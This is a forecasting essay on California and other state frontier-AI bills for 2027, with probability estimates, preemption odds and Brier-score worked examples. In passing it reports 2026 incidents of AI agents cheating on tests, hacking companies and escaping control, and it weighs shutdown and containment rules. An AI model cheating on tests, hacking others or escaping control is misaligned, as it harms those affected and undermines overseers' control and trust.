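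That list is a useful guide to what Becerra might sign. It leaves out new liability, limits on automated AI research and checks by computing providers, although he said he would "calibrate further" where the evidence called for it. His position changed within two months and could change again, but his public promise makes that harder.

Legislators introduced several bills on December 7, the first day of the 2027–28 session:

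- Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act. The advocacy groups Secure AI Project and Encode AI are its co-sponsors, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026).
- State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. Its sponsors are the same two groups and Attorney General Rob Bonta, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.
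- Lawmakers also announced a package that would temporarily ban self-improving AI, create safety standards and ensure that there are emergency shutdown plans, as KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reported.

Becker's bill is the most unusual of these. Large frontier developers would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, doing research and serving customers, and outsiders would verify the reports. The bill would also cap the computing power developers use to build more capable systems. After making formal findings and considering less burdensome options, the governor's emergency services office could set limits, delay a developer's internal use of models that automate AI research, and require a minimum share of computing power for reducing risks.

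CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* called these "speed limits" for AI. Like the cap in the November report, they have no counterpart in SB 1047.

Interest in new rules goes beyond a few sponsors. At an October hearing, California lawmakers questioned AI company executives and called for a "comprehensive" set of safeguards, according to *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026).

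The November report left some important choices to legislators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI noted that it doesn't settle who would choose and pay the organizations that verify developers' safety. The auditing nonprofit AVERI supported the report's proposal to count a company as a large frontier developer if it spends heavily on AI research, even without much revenue. That would close the gap left by SB 53's revenue test, but it would also lead some startups to oppose it.

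California sponsors can take most of the year to pass a bill. The session begins in earnest on January 4, according to Data Governance Signal. In 2025, the last year with a similar calendar, the legislature passed SB 53 in mid-September, and Newsom was still deciding on bills in October. Most California forecasts will therefore stay open until the fall unless Becerra calls a special session. The legislature works in two-year sessions (Tsukayama, 2025, *Trends to Watch in the California Legislature*), so a bill that stalls in 2027 may still pass in 2028.

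New sessions begin in 2027 in Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska and Tennessee, where legislators will have to reintroduce earlier bills. Texas and three other states hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so 2027 will be their first regular chance to respond to the incidents of 2026.

### The chance of federal preemption

Congress enacted no preemption in 2025 or 2026, despite several attempts. After two years without success, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 4 chance for 2027. The rule tends to overestimate the chance of rare events, so 20 percent is a reasonable estimate.

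There are reasons to raise the estimate. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported in September that Congress was unlikely to act on AI's dangers before the midterm elections, but members have since begun to plan for the Congress that meets in January. A Quinnipiac poll found that 91 percent of Americans want the country to establish safety guardrails for AI, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). The leading federal proposals combine guardrails with preemption, so demand for federal rules could also increase the risk that state rules are preempted.

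However, resistance to preemption is broad. In June 2026, 203 legislators from 42 states asked Congress to reject a proposed three-year ban on state rules for AI development. A Massachusetts Democrat and an Ohio Republican led the effort, according to State Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). The poll doesn't show that the public wants Congress to override state laws, since a person can support both federal and state guardrails.

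### An example: outside checks in California

The question is whether, by December 31, 2027, California will enact a law that requires some frontier developers to have an outside body regularly test their models or check their compliance. A law that makes evaluations optional, or only requires developers to disclose them, would not count.

A bill to make safety evaluations mandatory is almost certain to be introduced in 2027. Newsom's administration recommended such a duty, and State Senator Jerry McNerney has committed to a bill that would impose it. The forecast probability is 97 percent, which allows for a last-minute change of plan.

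Passage is harder to estimate. California's legislature has passed two major frontier AI bills, SB 1047 with audits and SB 53 without them. One success in two attempts suggests even odds, or 1. Conditions are now much better for the provision:

- Becerra supports independent verification, while Newsom had not asked for audits in 2025.
- Two laws from 2026 create a system for certifying verification organizations and registering auditors.
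- OpenAI has endorsed yearly audits in Illinois.
- The incidents of 2026 have made it harder to rely on companies' own assessments.

Together, these four changes might multiply the odds of passage by 4. Giving each change its own multiplier would double-count some effects, because the incidents probably contributed to some of the other changes. The possibility that legislators wait until 2028 might multiply the odds by 0.8. The resulting odds are 3.2 to 1, or a 76 percent chance of passage.

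If the provision passes, Becerra would probably sign it, with a 95 percent chance. Newsom vetoed roughly 15 percent of bills in some years, but a veto is less likely here because Becerra has promised a law of this kind. The remaining 5 percent is for a possible dispute over details or cost.

Without federal preemption, the overall chance is:

0.97 × 0.76 × 0.95 = 0.70

With preemption, California might still enact the duty, because Congress could act late in the year or exempt some kinds of checks. Legislators would have much less reason to finish the work if Congress acted first. Suppose the chance falls to 45 percent. With a 20 percent chance of preemption, the final estimate is:

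0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.45 = 0.65

This estimate is far above the 17 percent base rate. The odds have risen from 0.2 to about 1.9, a factor of nine, which requires strong evidence. The increase seems justified because most safety bills in 2025 had no governor or governor-elect publicly asking for them. But the factor of 4 in the passage estimate is a judgment that no data set can confirm. If that factor were 2, the chance of passage would be 62 percent, and the final estimate would be about 54 percent.

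### Why forecasts for different states are connected

The outcome of frontier AI legislation in one state is evidence about the outcomes in others, so forecasts for different states are not independent. States copy each other's texts and negotiate with the same companies, and one act of Congress could displace all of their laws.

The lawmakers behind the California, New York and Illinois laws also work together openly. On September 3, 2026, they issued a joint statement, *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026), describing as a warning the behavior of AI agents that had cheated on tests and hacked companies. Their cooperation makes it more likely that a successful provision in one state will soon appear in the others.

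Suppose five states each have a 10 percent chance of enacting a frontier AI law next year. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that no state enacts one is 0.9^5, or 59 percent, and the chance that at least three do is about 0.9 percent.

Now suppose there is an even chance that 2027 will be a year of high public concern. Each state's chance of acting is 18 percent if it is and 2 percent if it isn't. The average is still 10 percent per state, but the chance that none acts rises to 64 percent and the chance that at least three do rises to 2.2 percent. A forecaster who assumes independence would therefore underestimate the chance of a year with no new laws and the chance of a year with several.

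Provisions within one state are connected too. California's legislators could put outside checks, incident reports and shutdown powers in the same bill, and all three would fail if the bill did.

### Forecasts to the end of 2027

The probabilities below are the author's estimates. They cover laws enacted between December 8, 2026, and December 31, 2027, even if the duties start later. The estimates for states outside California assume that the same parties stay in control.

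| State | What must become law | Author's estimate | Likely form | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Developers must report a model that escapes control or hacks another company, even if nobody is hurt | 70% | A wider definition of incidents in SB 53 | The 2026 incidents exposed this gap |
| California | An outside body must regularly test models or check compliance | 65% | State-certified organizations, starting in 2028 or later | Becerra has promised independent verification |
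| California | Developers must be able to shut down models they control | 60% | A tested containment and shutdown plan | The duty is in Newsom's recommendations and close to what the December package proposes |
| California | A state official can order a shutdown without first going to court | 50% | A short emergency order with a quick appeal | Becerra wants the power, but companies will probably resist it |
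| California | The state can limit automated AI research | 30% | A standby power that requires formal findings | The attorney general backs a bill, but Becerra has not promised one |
| California | People harmed in an AI catastrophe can sue frontier developers under a new law | 5% | A claim limited to mass-casualty events | No state frontier AI law includes one |
| California | Computing providers must check customers who could train a frontier model | 5% | A narrower version of SB 1047's clause | No state frontier AI law includes it |
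| New York | Large developers must have a yearly third-party audit | 20% | A clause close to Illinois's | Illinois has a ready text, but New York's own law is still new |
| Massachusetts | Outside bodies must regularly assess models' catastrophic risks | 20% | Reviews less often than every 120 days | The Senate has approved such reviews, but the House has not |
| Utah | Large developers must publish a safety framework | 10% | A framework combined with a child protection plan | The sponsor is returning, but the White House may object again |
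| Any state except California, New York and Illinois | Large developers must publish a safety framework | 60% | California's thresholds with local additions | New states adopted this duty in both 2025 and 2026 |

Broader incident reporting is the provision most likely to appear because it would cost companies little, directly address the events that prompted the recommendations, and fit SB 53's existing system. The main dispute will be over which events count, since a broad definition could require companies to report every minor test failure. A law that only shortened the current reporting deadline would not fulfill the forecast.

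The forecasts treat a requirement that developers be able to shut down a model separately from a state power to order a shutdown. A company can meet the requirement by preparing and testing a procedure. Legislators will find it harder to agree on the details of the state power, because it lets an official interrupt a company's business. They could easily drop that power and keep the requirement to pass the bill.

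An immediate moratorium on self-improving AI would also count as a limit on automated AI research, but most of the 30 percent probability is for a standby power to set limits. Newsom's report recommended only the standby power, and Becerra could accept it more easily because he could sign the bill without deciding that the danger had already arrived. Measuring compliance would be difficult, since ordinary software development and automated AI research can use the same models and computers. Becker's monthly reports might survive even if the power to set limits doesn't, and tracking them would require a separate question.

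Liability has a low estimate for a different reason. Phillips-Robins and Singer identified liability for critical harms as one of SB 1047's most controversial features, and the frontier AI bills of 2025 moved away from it toward disclosure. Becerra's four goals don't include it either. The forecast concerns a new right to sue. If Becker, Bauer-Kahan or another sponsor raised SB 53's penalties, that would not count, because only the attorney general can seek them.

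Customer checks would have required cloud companies to collect information about their competitors' projects. Phillips-Robins and Singer reported worries about surveillance and the sharing of business information. Becker's proposal to require developers to account for their own computing power avoids some of this problem and may reduce the demand for checks by providers. The 5 percent estimate allows for a new incident in which someone secretly trains a dangerous model on rented computers.

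The Massachusetts estimate of about 20 percent combines two routes. The first is the economic development bill. There may be a 50 percent chance that negotiators finish it before the session ends on January 5, and a 30 percent chance that a finished bill includes outside assessments of catastrophic risk, which together give 15 percent. The second route is a new bill in 2027, which adds about 5 points. The estimate should change quickly, because the outcome of the first route will be known within a month.

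New York legislators could reuse Illinois's audit clause, which drew on their own earlier bill. OpenAI's support for audits removes one likely opponent. But New York's new office is just starting work, and legislators may prefer to see what it does before adding duties. The office might also seek more disclosure through regulations, which would not count as laws enacted by the legislature.

At least one new state adopted a safety framework requirement in each of 2025 and 2026. From this short record, Laplace's rule gives a 3/4 chance that a fourth state will adopt one in 2027. The estimate here is lower because Congress might intervene and the most willing states have probably already acted. It is still much higher than the estimate for Utah alone because many legislatures could adopt the requirement.

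### Computing the Brier score

The Brier score measures how far a set of probabilities was from what happened. For each forecast, subtract the outcome from the probability and square the result. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average of the squares:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

N is the number of forecasts, p is each probability and o is each outcome. A perfect score is 0, and the worst is 1. Assigning every event a 50 percent chance always gives a score of 0.25.

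The 65 percent forecast that California will enact outside checks scores (0.65 − 1)², or 0.12, if the state enacts them and (0.65 − 0)², or 0.42, if it doesn't. Squaring penalizes confident errors heavily, so a 95 percent forecast of something that doesn't happen scores 0.90.

Take three California forecasts as an example. Suppose the state enacts wider incident reports and outside checks but no limits on automated AI research:

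| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider incident reports | 0.70 | 1 | 0.0900 |
| Outside checks | 0.65 | 1 | 0.1225 |
| Limits on automated AI research | 0.30 | 0 | 0.0900 |

The squared errors add up to 0.3025, so the Brier score is 0.10.

One way to judge the forecasts' score is to compare it with the score from giving every event the base rate of 17 percent. If all five events with estimates of at least 50 percent happen and the other six don't, the 11 forecasts would score 0.09 and the base rate would score 0.33. If none of the 11 events happens, the forecasts would score 0.19 and the base rate 0.03.

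The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether California passes its main bills, since four of the five most likely events are there. One correct judgment about California could produce a good score, or a single act of Congress a bad one, so one year of only 11 connected forecasts can't show much about a forecaster's skill. If the estimates are well calibrated, meaning that events given a 60 percent chance happen about 60 percent of the time, the expected score is about 0.17.

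Scoring each stage separately also helps, because the final score alone would hide which estimate was wrong. If legislators pass outside checks and Becerra vetoes them, a forecaster who gave passage a 76 percent chance and expected a signature did well on the first stage and badly on the second. The signature estimate is conditional on passage, so it shouldn't be scored if the legislature never passes the provision.

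Forecasters should also publish each change to their estimates with its date, because scoring only the final estimate would reward people who wait until the answer is almost known. For example, if the California legislature passes a requirement for outside checks in September, only the governor's signature remains, and the estimate should rise to 95 percent.

One solution is to average the daily scores. Suppose someone gives outside checks a 65 percent chance of becoming law for 200 days and a 90 percent chance for the next 190, and the provision becomes law. The daily scores are 0.1225 and 0.01, for an average of 0.068. Someone who kept the forecast at 50 percent until the last week would score close to 0.25.
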